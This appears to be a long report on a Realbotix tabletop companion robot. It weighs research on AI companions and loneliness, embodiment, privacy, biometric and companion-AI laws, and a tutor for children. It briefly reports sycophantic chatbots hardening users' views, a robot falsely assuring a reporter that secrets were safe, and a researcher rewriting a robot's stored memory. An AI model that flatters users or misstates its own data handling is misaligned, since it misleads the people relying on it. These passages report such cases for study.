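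The AI's manner seems to matter a great deal. In another experiment with 1,381 people, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model, GPT-4, different instructions. The caring companion version lowered loneliness by 8.7 points and the formal assistant by 2.1. A version that would help only with arithmetic, units and grammar had no significant effect. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, and feeling heard explained more of the benefit than how competent the chatbot seemed. For tabletop owners, the instructions that make Aria warm may therefore matter more than the choice between ChatGPT and Claude.

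De Freitas and colleagues also had 314 people talk to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their average loneliness score fell from 36.6 to 30.7 during each session. But they began their sessions no less lonely than a comparison group of 362 people who only filled in a daily survey, so most of the relief seems to have worn off by the next day. The comparison group scored 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth.

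Temporary relief may still be worth having. The cheapest Realbotix plan allows about 20 minutes of talk a day, which is enough for a session of this length. Someone who dreads the evenings could save those minutes for then.

Harvard Business School funded part of this research, and the researchers declared no conflicts of interest. The *Journal of Consumer Research* published a revised version in 2026, also called *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*.

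### Does the relief last for weeks or months?

The benefit mostly disappears in longer experiments. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial with first-semester university students. Guingrich and Graziano compared a companion chatbot with word games in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). Fang, Liu and colleagues tested different kinds of chatbot conversation for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation with an AI tool every day in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026).

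All four teams assigned people to groups at random, so any differences between the groups at the end probably come from what people did rather than who they were.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Comparison | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 students | 2 weeks | Texting a fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | Chatbot no better than the journal, fellow student better than both |
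| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people | 3 weeks | Word games | No overall effect |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people | 4 weeks | Other types of chatbot conversation | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Loneliness rose |

The student trial is the clearest comparison with human company. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student, and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot or kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot improved students' mood compared with the journal. It also expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were less likely to express empathy in return.

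Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, thinks people need to give support as well as receive it. If so, better speech or a better face won't solve the problem, because the robot doesn't need its owner's support. But Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, pointed out that students have many chances to meet people. She thinks AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults, who are the buyers Kiguel has in mind.

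The MIT and OpenAI trial is useful mainly because it tested speech, which is how the tabletop robot communicates. Fang and colleagues compared text with a neutral voice and with a more engaging one. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, they reported that voice initially seemed to help with loneliness. In their revised analysis, they found no significant effect of either voice or topic. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

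This trial can't show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because every participant used one. Participants also talked to it for only about five minutes a day. Four of the 11 researchers worked at OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the result, though the finding that heavy users fare worse is unfavorable to its product.

The French trial had over 12 times as many participants as the MIT one, and it did have a group that carried on as usual. After 28 days, the people who talked to AI were lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than that group. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that they had still enjoyed the conversations. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong brooding.

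These results are compatible with the earlier experiments, because De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt right after a chat, while Fréget and colleagues asked after a month of chats. A chat can comfort someone at the time, even though chatting regularly may do nothing for their loneliness or even add to it.

The French participants also differed from typical buyers of a companion robot. They came from the general population, so most presumably had people to see. The researchers asked them to talk to AI whether or not they wanted to, and they used general AI tools they chose themselves rather than a character with a stable personality.

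No trial of this size has lasted a year. The nearest substitute is *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for 12 months without telling them whether to use chatbots. When people turned to chatbots more for company, they tended to feel more isolated later, and lonelier people tended to turn to chatbots more. Both effects were small, and the first appeared only with a single question about emotional isolation, not with a broader measure of social connection.

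### Does the machine replace human company?

The French trial provides the best evidence that talking to AI can replace time with people. Osmonbekov reports that participants who talked to AI ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the daily conversations very probably caused the change. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall effect on people's relationships in a much smaller trial.

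Heavier chatbot use appears to be linked to slightly lower well-being over a year. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app with many chatbot characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used the chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Someone one standard deviation above average in use scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through this link with in-person time, a difference too small for any individual to notice.

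It's also unclear whether chatbot use or reduced time with other people came first, because Zhang and colleagues measured that time only in the second survey. A person's friends may have moved away before they turned to the chatbot. And 63% of the original participants didn't return for the second survey. At the start, those who returned had been less happy and had used the chatbot less intensively than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for this, but that can't fully replace the missing answers.

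An isolated owner has less human contact to lose, which favours Kiguel's argument. But another study from the same Stanford laboratory found that, among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, those who used chatbots intensively had lower well-being, especially if they were looking for companionship (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026). This was a single survey of 1,131 people, and the result may only mean that the unhappiest people with small circles used the chatbots most.

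A robot could also change how often other people visit or call. Kiguel told Koetsier that families of people with dementia want something to track whether a parent is taking medication and report back. A daughter who used to phone her father every evening to check might stop once the robot does it, and he would lose that conversation. Or she might keep calling and talk about something more pleasant. None of these studies measured how relatives respond.

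### Two decades of robots for older people

Researchers have studied physical companion robots for about two decades, mostly with older people. The results look better than those of the longer chatbot trials, but the studies are smaller and many have no comparison group.

The classic example is PARO, a furry robotic baby seal from Japan that moves and makes noises when people stroke or talk to it. In *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (2013), Hayley Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned 40 residents of a care home in Auckland to sessions with PARO or to ordinary activities. Over 12 weeks, loneliness fell more in the PARO group.

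A later trial tested how much the robotics contributed. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities for ten weeks. Some had PARO, some had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and some had usual care. The working seal increased pleasure and reduced agitation seen on video more than usual care did, but it beat the switched-off seal only at holding people's attention.

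Part of PARO's benefit seems to come from having something soft to hold. The tabletop robot can't sit in anyone's lap but offers conversation, so ElliQ is a closer comparison.

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, also sits on a table and talks. It is about the size of a small lamp, and its head swivels, nods and lights up but has no face. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, one owner, a 63-year-old retired administrative assistant in Maryland, says it asks how she slept and remembers her cat's name.

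New York State's Office for the Aging gave ElliQ to more than 800 older residents. According to The Hustle's *Can robots help cure loneliness?*, half of the owners used it for companionship, and 96% reported that it helped to reduce loneliness. This is strong evidence that people liked the robot but much weaker evidence that it made them less lonely. The programme had no comparison group, and people tend to be kind about something they received free, so they may call the robot helpful even if they are about as lonely as before.

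ElliQ may also bring some owners closer to other people. The Robot Report describes a paper in which 56% of users reported feeling more connected to others, but Intuition Robotics supplied the data. In late October, UTMB (2026), a medical university in Texas, was still recruiting older adults for an independent study of how ElliQ might help them manage their health at home.

#### What the newer studies add

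In a recent Japanese trial, *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in and around Tokyo. Half received a small robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, while the others waited. Human operators and relatives held the conversations through the robot, so any benefit could have come from human contact, which the tabletop robot doesn't supply.

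In October 2026, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* examined whose loneliness changed most in the same trial. It combined 67 people from both groups, since those who waited also received the robot later. Combining the groups helps identify who might benefit, but it removes the comparison with people who had no robot.

The most favourable overall figure comes from *Wired for companionship* (2025), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 19 studies of social robots and older adults. Loneliness fell by an average of 0.59 standard deviations, more than twice the drop after a 15-minute chat with an AI companion. In the eight studies with a control group, the average drop was 0.88 standard deviations.

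Results varied widely across the eight controlled studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly one robot programme in five would leave people no better off or even lonelier. The range of uncertainty around the 0.88 runs from a huge benefit to almost none. The average is also a poor guide to any particular robot, because "social robot" covers so many different machines.

*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes individual studies with results that are just as mixed. In a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, loneliness and depression improved more among the 30 with an AI care robot than among the 30 without one. Some groups of people using Hyodol, another care robot, had slightly lower loneliness scores, but the changes weren't statistically significant. People in London and Osaka who tried a companion robot with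 a language model liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation. The tabletop robot could have the same problems.

### What does a body add?

In *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (2015), Jamy Li reviewed 33 experiments and found that people were generally more persuaded by a robot in the room than by the same robot on a screen, and viewed it more positively. A robot on video did no better than an animated character, so the benefit seems to come from the robot's physical presence rather than just from its having a body.

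Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues had a humanoid robot ask people to do odd things, such as throwing books into a bin. People were more likely to obey when the robot was beside them than when they saw it on a screen (*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, 2011). That is useful in a machine that reminds someone to take a pill, but it doesn't show that a robot in the room is better company than one on a screen.

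In two small experiments reported in *Are Physically Embodied Social Agents Better than Disembodied Social Agents?* (2006), Kwan Min Lee and colleagues found that lonely people responded more warmly to social robots than other people did. A physical robot that responded to touch felt more like a social presence than its on-screen version. But a physical robot that didn't respond to touch did worse than the on-screen version, perhaps because people are inclined to touch a physical robot.

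This could be a problem for a robot with soft, lifelike skin and no arms, because an owner may well stroke its cheek or want to hold its hand. Buyers could ask Realbotix whether the tabletop robot senses touch.

A stronger sense of presence may also increase the drawbacks. *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which AI companions improved users' mental health but harmed their relationships with other people. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared through augmented reality, which places a digital figure in the user's surroundings, than when it used only text. A physical head on the table might strengthen both effects further, though nobody has tested that.

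In the missing experiment, researchers would give half of a group the tabletop robot and the other half the same character on a tablet, then compare the two halves' loneliness after six months. Realbotix will be able to run it once the robots' promised digital counterparts exist.

### Does a human face help or hurt?

Realbotix is betting that people want a companion that looks human. The best-known reason to doubt this is the uncanny valley, the unease that nearly human faces can cause. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori, who proposed the idea in 1970, suggested that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the likeness is close enough for small faults to become disturbing.

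Maya Mathur and David Reichling (2016), in *Navigating a Social World with Robot Partners*, tested this with pictures of 80 real robot faces. Likeability rose as the faces became more human, dropped for nearly human ones, and rose again for the most human ones. Realbotix's robots look more convincing in photographs than in motion, so still pictures are a generous test for them.

Much of the unease seems to come from features that don't match. Wade Mitchell and colleagues (2011) found that a human with a synthetic voice and a robot with a human voice both seemed eerier than a human or robot with a matching voice (*A Mismatch in the Human Realism of Face and Voice Produces an Uncanny Valley*). On a realistic silicone face, a long pause before answering or lips that lag behind the words could have the same effect. Owners would probably forgive those faults more easily in a device that looks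 like a lamp.

PARO avoids the problem because hardly anyone knows enough about real baby seals to notice when the robot's behavior is wrong. But everyone knows how a human face should move. Tangermann, in *“Companionship” Robot That Its Creator Says Is Definitely Not a Sex Robot*, found the "dazed expression" of Realbotix's Aria unsettling at CES. That is one journalist's reaction, but a lifelike face makes such details important.

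*Age-Related Differences in the Uncanny Valley Effect* (Tu et al., 2020) found the uncanny valley effect among younger and middle-aged adults in Taiwan, but not among older adults, who preferred the humanlike robots. *Persistence of the Uncanny Valley* (Złotowski et al., 2015) found that robots seemed less eerie after repeated interactions. An older owner who sees the robot's face every day may therefore be much less bothered by it than someone who sees it once at a trade fair.

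A lifelike face probably puts people off more at first than in daily use. Its benefit is just as uncertain, because no trial has found that it relieves loneliness better than a simple face. Many users came to like PARO and ElliQ, neither of which has a human face.

### A companion that never objects

Rabbi Daniel Nivens, who writes on AI ethics, objects that a machine built to please can't hold its owner accountable as people in a real relationship do. "Accountability is an essence of a relationship," he told Mitchell. A spouse or friend can ask why you were so thoughtless, and you can apologise. Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion’* (2026) quotes a Chinese social media user with a similar complaint about UBTech's U1. The user feared that people would pay a fortune for an "endlessly gentle and compliant" partner and walk away from real ones at the first friction.

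Experimental evidence supports the worry. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people talk to AI about personal conflicts. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly and trusted it more. A company that gives customers what they prefer could therefore end up selling the more harmful version.

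Realbotix could reduce this effect by instructing its characters to disagree when an owner is being unfair. That would address Cheng's finding better than Nivens's, because an owner can't really wrong a robot, and the robot can't be hurt, forgive or leave. It may be useful for the robot to tell an owner to apologise to a sister, but the owner is still accountable to her, not to the robot.

The objection is much weaker where human companions are absent or worn out. Nivens, too, sees a place for robots in dementia care, where an aide may have to answer the same question all day and a machine could do so with "endless patience". A person with dementia needs calm and kindness far more than criticism. But they may also believe a lifelike robot is a real person, which some families will find comforting and others deceptive.

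Another reply is that a robot could give shy people practice at conversation, and Nivens allowed that it might train some very unsociable people to hold one. This is plausible for someone who freezes when a stranger speaks. But a partner that always seems interested teaches only the easy part of conversation, and the students in the UBC trial got less practice at giving support with the chatbot than with each other. Practice is a convincing reason to own the robot only if the owner goes on to talk to more people.

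Global Times reported that another Chinese social media user welcomed the idea of a companion that would "never betray you or abandon you". Families who owned Moxie might doubt that a robot can offer this, because their children's robot depended on a company that ran out of money.

The answer depends largely on what the owner would otherwise be doing. The robot takes little away from someone who would be sitting in silence, but it may be a poor substitute for a phone call to a friend, even if the owner enjoys the robot more. Families can check whether it is replacing time with people by keeping a rough count of calls, visits and outings before and after it arrives.

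### From chatbots and seals to a talking torso

The evidence on short-term relief probably applies fairly well to the tabletop robot, because it too can offer a caring conversation, like the chatbots in those experiments. The effect could be larger than De Freitas and colleagues measured, because language models have improved greatly since GPT-4 and a robot in the room is harder to ignore than a chat window. Slow replies or odd facial expressions could cancel some of that advantage.

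The longer chatbot trials give good reason to doubt that daily conversation alone cures loneliness, but they are a weaker guide here because most participants were not housebound or widowed, and none had paid $11,950 for a companion. People who spend that much may try harder to benefit from it, and may also be more reluctant to admit that it hasn't helped.

The robot studies apply least to Realbotix's tabletop robot, even though they used physical machines. A seal that people stroke and a small robot controlled by human operators are very different from an armless talking head. ElliQ is the closest match, but its most impressive figures come from a programme without a comparison group.

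A lonely person can test the conversation, the most important part of the product, before buying the robot by talking to a voice companion on a phone or tablet for a month. If the conversations become tiresome, a silicone face is unlikely to make them more enjoyable. If they help, and the person sees friends and family as often as before, the robot becomes a more reasonable purchase, although a physical face may not add enough to justify the price.

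## What protects the owner's data and wellbeing?

Realbotix promises to keep an owner's conversations and memories local, but whenever a cloud language model answers, part of both goes to another company. Realbotix also relies mostly on the safeguards of suppliers like that one to protect the owner's wellbeing. State laws on companion chatbots add some protection and probably cover the tabletop robot, even though legislators had apps in mind.

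### What does the robot collect?

Even without a camera, a companion robot takes in what people say to it and keeps notes on whatever seems worth bringing up again. In a lonely household, those notes will often be about illness, money and family quarrels. Vinci also collects data on faces and guesses at mood. 유진 (2026), in *기기값 8000만원에 월 구독료까지 요구한 AI 로봇…“하루 20분 수다 떨면 입 닫는다*, gives Vinci's price as $24,950, so few tabletop owners are likely to buy it.

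Realbotix markets Vinci to businesses partly as a tool for gathering data. According to its press release on the Ericsson robot, clients can learn who is interacting with the robot, what they are doing, how they seem to feel, and how their engagement changes over time. A household needs the robot to identify people so that it greets the right person, but has little use for the other data.

The company promises much more restraint with the new line. GeekWeek reports that the promise to keep memories and chat history local also covers face recognition data. According to Safa, Realbotix also says it doesn't receive or use the data for advertising. That wording could mean the company receives no data at all, or only that it receives none for advertising. In the second case, it could still collect conversations to fix faults or train software, and Kiguel told Mitchell that he was looking into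 building his own models.

Sue Ennis of Intima, the sister company, made a similar promise about the next RealDolls. She told Fullerton that everything except a count of physical interactions stays on the user's device, and that the company can't read conversations. Realbotix LLC may not make the same exception, but buyers may want to ask, because a promise to keep data local often covers the content of conversations but not their frequency.

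The privacy policy and terms at checkout matter more than any press summary because the FTC can act against a company that breaks its published promises. Both are worth reading before paying the $199, which 유진 reports is not refundable if buyers change their minds. Mozilla Foundation's *Realdoll X* found no privacy policy for the app that controlled an earlier talking doll from the older side of the business, and the company didn't answer Mozilla's questions.

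### Where does one sentence go?

If the tabletop robot works similarly to Realbotix's earlier robots, several parties could receive some of what an owner says, including private remarks like "I haven't slept properly since Frank died." Realbotix wrote in its FAQ for the earlier robots that they had no microphones, so the phone or computer running the controller app picked up the owner's speech. The app ran in the cloud.

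| Who | What they may receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Realbotix or its cloud host | The sentence, as sound or text | If the controller still runs in the cloud |
| A speech recognition company | The owner's voice | Unless a device at home writes the transcript |
| The language model company | The sentence, the recent conversation and any notes about Frank | Whenever the owner uses a cloud model |
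| Microsoft | The text of the reply | If Azure still handles the lip-sync |
| Relatives, doctors or nurses | Reports on medication | If the family uses the monitoring that Kiguel described to Koetsier |

Safa reports that information can reach an outside AI provider when its service answers, which is the main exception to the promise to keep data local. Many owners will routinely use such services, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are among the robot's selling points.

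The exception covers memories as well as new sentences. A note about Frank can stay on a disk at home for months, then go to the model company the first time the owner mentions being tired. An owner who switches from ChatGPT to Claude may have told both companies about Frank.

The model companies limit what they do with such text. By default, OpenAI doesn't train its models on what developers send through its API, and it has generally kept the text for up to 30 days to check for misuse. These limits offer decent protection, but OpenAI still stores the text remotely.

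Running the AI model on a home computer closes the largest privacy gap. RoboticsTomorrow's *Realbotix Advances Third Party AI Integration for its Humanoid Robots* lists DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, among those that owners of earlier robots could connect. DeepSeek's own cloud service stores conversations in China, but the same model running at home needn't send them anywhere. A reply such as "I'm sorry, you must miss Frank terribly" would still go to Microsoft if the robot used Azure to speak it.

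A recent security failure at another robot maker is a strong argument for keeping a robot's memories at home. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* describes how the researcher Sammy Azdoufal gained access to 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 children's profiles. The company's service had turned the conversations into descriptions of its users. One described a 52-year-old woman as feeling isolated and having trouble trusting her family, which a scammer could exploit.

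Azdoufal could also rewrite a robot's memory. In a test with a reporter from The Verge, he made an Eiliko claim that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash. When the reporter had asked earlier whether it shared what it heard, the robot had replied, "Your secrets are safe with me." A language model can produce that sentence whether or not it is true, so owners can't learn much about the robot's privacy by asking it.

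Nothing connects Realbotix with that failure, but a companion's memory holds the same kind of material. If each household stores its own, an intruder has to break into each household's data separately.

In the company's earlier robots, the link between the app and the robot was less protected than the link to the cloud. Realbotix wrote that the app link relied on the security of the home's Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, while sensitive data travelled to its servers over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that banks' websites use. The app link mainly carried movement commands, so an intruder on the Wi-Fi was more likely to change the robot's facial expression than to read its memories.

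### How local is a character that follows you around?

For the companion to move from the robot to its owner's phone, its memories must be transferred too. There are three common ways to do this.

The devices could copy the memories directly to each other over the home Wi-Fi. This fits the promise best, but a phone away from home would have only the memories it copied before leaving. The devices could instead encrypt the memories with a key that only they hold and sync them through a server, which would store them without its operator being able to read them. Or Realbotix could keep an ordinary copy in the cloud. This is the easiest option to build, but it would be hard to describe as local.

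Realbotix wrote in its FAQ that the older robots' memory was "stored locally within the cloud", which is contradictory if taken literally. It may have meant that each customer had a separate storage area, which is useful but different from keeping the data at home. The company also promised that the system "can be configured" so that only the owner has access. A buyer should ask whether the robot arrives configured that way or has to be set up later.

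Knowing what happens to the character's memories if the owner loses every device would mostly settle whether the privacy promise is true. If Realbotix can restore them without a password or recovery key that only the owner has, then the company or its cloud host probably has a copy it can read. If the memories are gone for good, the promise is probably true.

### What about visitors' faces?

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the strictest US law on face recognition. Before a company collects a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face geometry, it must tell that person in writing why and for how long it will use the data, and get their written consent. It must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. People can sue without showing that they lost money, and can recover $1,000 per violation if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless. Under a 2024 amendment,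 repeated scans of one person count as a single violation.

An owner can easily consent while setting up the robot. According to Biometric Update, the earlier vision system learned faces from selfies that users uploaded through the controller app, and the app could ask for a signature at that point. A visiting plumber won't have signed anything, but Vinci still has to measure the plumber's face to determine that it is unfamiliar.

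Whether Realbotix would be liable depends largely on where the measurements go and who controls them. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court threw out a case about the iPhone's face and fingerprint locks because the data stayed on users' devices and under their control. But in *Hazlitt v. Apple* (2020), a federal judge refused to dismiss a case about Apple's Photos app, which also worked on the device. The plaintiffs said the app scanned every face in a user's pictures and that users couldn't turn this off.

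A visitor's situation seems closer to that of someone in those photos than to that of a locked phone's owner. Vinci would be safer if owners could turn recognition off and delete any stored face data.

In a third case, *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the numbers Facebook briefly computed from a non-user's photo fell outside the Illinois law because they couldn't identify anyone. That reasoning offers a good defence if a robot measures a visitor's face, finds no match and discards the numbers. The defence would be much weaker if the robot saved the face to recognise the visitor later.

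The Illinois law applies to individuals as well as companies, so an owner who stores a friend's face without asking could in theory be liable. A friend seems unlikely to sue over this, but asking first takes little effort.

Realbotix could also choose not to sell Vinci in Illinois, as Sony did with Aibo, its robot dog that recognises faces. Visitors have less protection in other states. Texas requires notice and consent when someone captures a face scan for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can sue, and most states have no comparable law.

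### Who is responsible for safe replies?

Kiguel told Mitchell in February that his policy was to follow his AI suppliers' practices. That is a sensible starting point for a small firm that couldn't match those companies' safety testing, but the suppliers' safety record is in dispute. Mitchell counted 13 lawsuits against OpenAI at the time alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged dangerous behaviour, including suicide.

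A robot that uses a supplier's model through an API gets the safeguards trained into the model, but not those built into the supplier's app. The model tends to refuse some requests and to respond carefully to a person in distress. ChatGPT's parental controls belong to the ChatGPT app, so Realbotix would have to build any similar controls for the robot itself.

The supplier tested its model without Aria, the character that Realbotix adds. An instruction to be warm and loyal could make the model slower to contradict an owner who says that the neighbours are poisoning the cat. 유진 reports that the $199 plan lets owners apply a custom personality, so neither the supplier nor Realbotix will have tested some of the characters.

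Memory adds a problem that develops more slowly. If the software saves "the neighbours are poisoning the cat" as a fact, every later conversation can start from it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in very long conversations, and using a companion that remembers for years is in some ways like having one very long conversation.

An owner who connects a model running on a home computer may lose the supplier's protection altogether. Many people share versions of open models that have been deliberately trained not to refuse requests, and no company watches for misuse on a home computer. Realbotix could run its own check on every reply before the robot speaks it, whichever model wrote it. That would protect owners better than a policy of following suppliers, though the robot would pause slightly longer before speaking.

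Privacy makes the robot's mistakes harder to catch. In its FAQ, Realbotix called human monitoring and feedback "critical" for catching false or strange answers, but it also promised that nobody at the company would see conversations without the owner's permission. If both are true, the owner has to do the monitoring, and may be the person least able to notice that something has gone wrong.

Courts haven't established who is liable when an AI companion does harm. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims against Google and the maker of Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She accused Google of contributing to the technology. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how to divide the blame between the two companies.

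Press reports of the launch list therapy among the tabletop robot's intended uses, which makes protections for owners more important. Kiguel told Mitchell that people in the US military had approached him about therapy for combat trauma. Illinois has banned companies from offering therapy through AI without a licensed professional since August 2025, so marketing the robot for "wellness" would be safer than marketing it for therapy.

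### Do the companion AI laws cover a robot?

New York's law on companion AI took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, took effect in January 2026.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Saying that it is AI | Required if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human | Required at the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and every three hours in a long one |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol to detect the danger and refer the user to crisis services |
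| Known minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content | No separate rules when the law took effect |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

SB 243 covers AI that converses in ordinary language, gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The tabletop robot closely fits this definition, which doesn't require a screen. The law exempts voice-controlled speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir the user's emotions. Realbotix sells the robot as a friend, so it could hardly claim that exemption. The law also exempts bots that only do customer service, so a robot covered in a home could be exempt if it were used only to serve customers at a hotel desk.

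New York's definition is narrower, because a system must do three things: remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask emotional questions without prompting, and keep up a dialogue about the user's personal life. Only the second condition is in doubt. A robot that speaks only when spoken to might escape the law. But one of Vinci's advertised purposes is to read faces in order to ask questions like "You look sad, did something happen?", and a robot that does so would be covered.

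California may not require an announcement that the robot isn't human, because few people will mistake an armless torso on a table for a person. New York requires one anyway, so a person with dementia could hear every day that the friendly face is not human. Some families will be glad of the reminder, but others will hate it.

If a user mentions self-harm, an app can show a crisis line number to tap. The robot has to say the number aloud, slowly enough for a distressed person to write it down, or send it to a paired phone.

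From July 2027, about when the robots are due to ship, California will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. If every conversation stays in the owner's home, Realbotix won't have this number. The robot could send the company only the count, but that would still be a small exception to keeping data "local".

Both laws probably still apply to Realbotix if another model is connected. California's law applies to whoever makes the companion platform available, and New York's applies to whoever operates or provides the companion. Realbotix would still supply the character, memory and voice.

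Federal regulators have so far only studied companion chatbots as a category. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test their chatbots, protect children and make money from engagement. No robot maker was among them. The FTC can order such studies without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. A similar study of social media and video services took from December 2020 to September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029, about two years after the first tabletop robots reach their owners.

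### A tutor for "your son or daughter"

In February, Kiguel told Mitchell that Realbotix would never market its products as a babysitter, caregiver or emotional support for anyone under 18. In November, he described to Koetsier a $5-a-month digital tutor for "your son or daughter", available at any hour.

The two statements don't contradict each other, since he had already mentioned talks with schools about tutoring in the February interview. A child can learn fractions from a machine without confiding in it. But Kiguel sells the tutor as a digital twin of a companion robot, and he told Koetsier that the company's AI "builds a connection with the human". A 13-year-old who gets homework help from it every evening may eventually mention being bullied, and a promise about marketing doesn't determine how the tutor responds.

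Other companies have set stricter limits for minors. UBTech sells its U1 only to adults, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Realbotix could create a separate tutor character that sticks to schoolwork, keeps no notes on feelings and directs a worried child to an adult.

The tutor would also face stricter legal rules than the tabletop robot. California's rules for minors apply when an operator knows that the user is one, and Realbotix would find it hard to claim it didn't know this about a product for customers' children. For children under 13, federal law requires an online service to get a parent's verified consent before collecting personal information, including recordings of the child's voice. Realbotix might be held responsible even if a supplier's code collected the data. In September 2025 the FTC brought a case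 against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, because another company's code in its app had collected children's locations.

The suppliers also have rules about children. Google's terms for developers have barred them from using Gemini in services for under-18s, and OpenAI's have forbidden customers to send it personal information about children under 13. If Kiguel follows his suppliers' practices, as he says, these rules limit which models he can use for the tutor. He could use his own model instead, but he would then be responsible for the safeguards.
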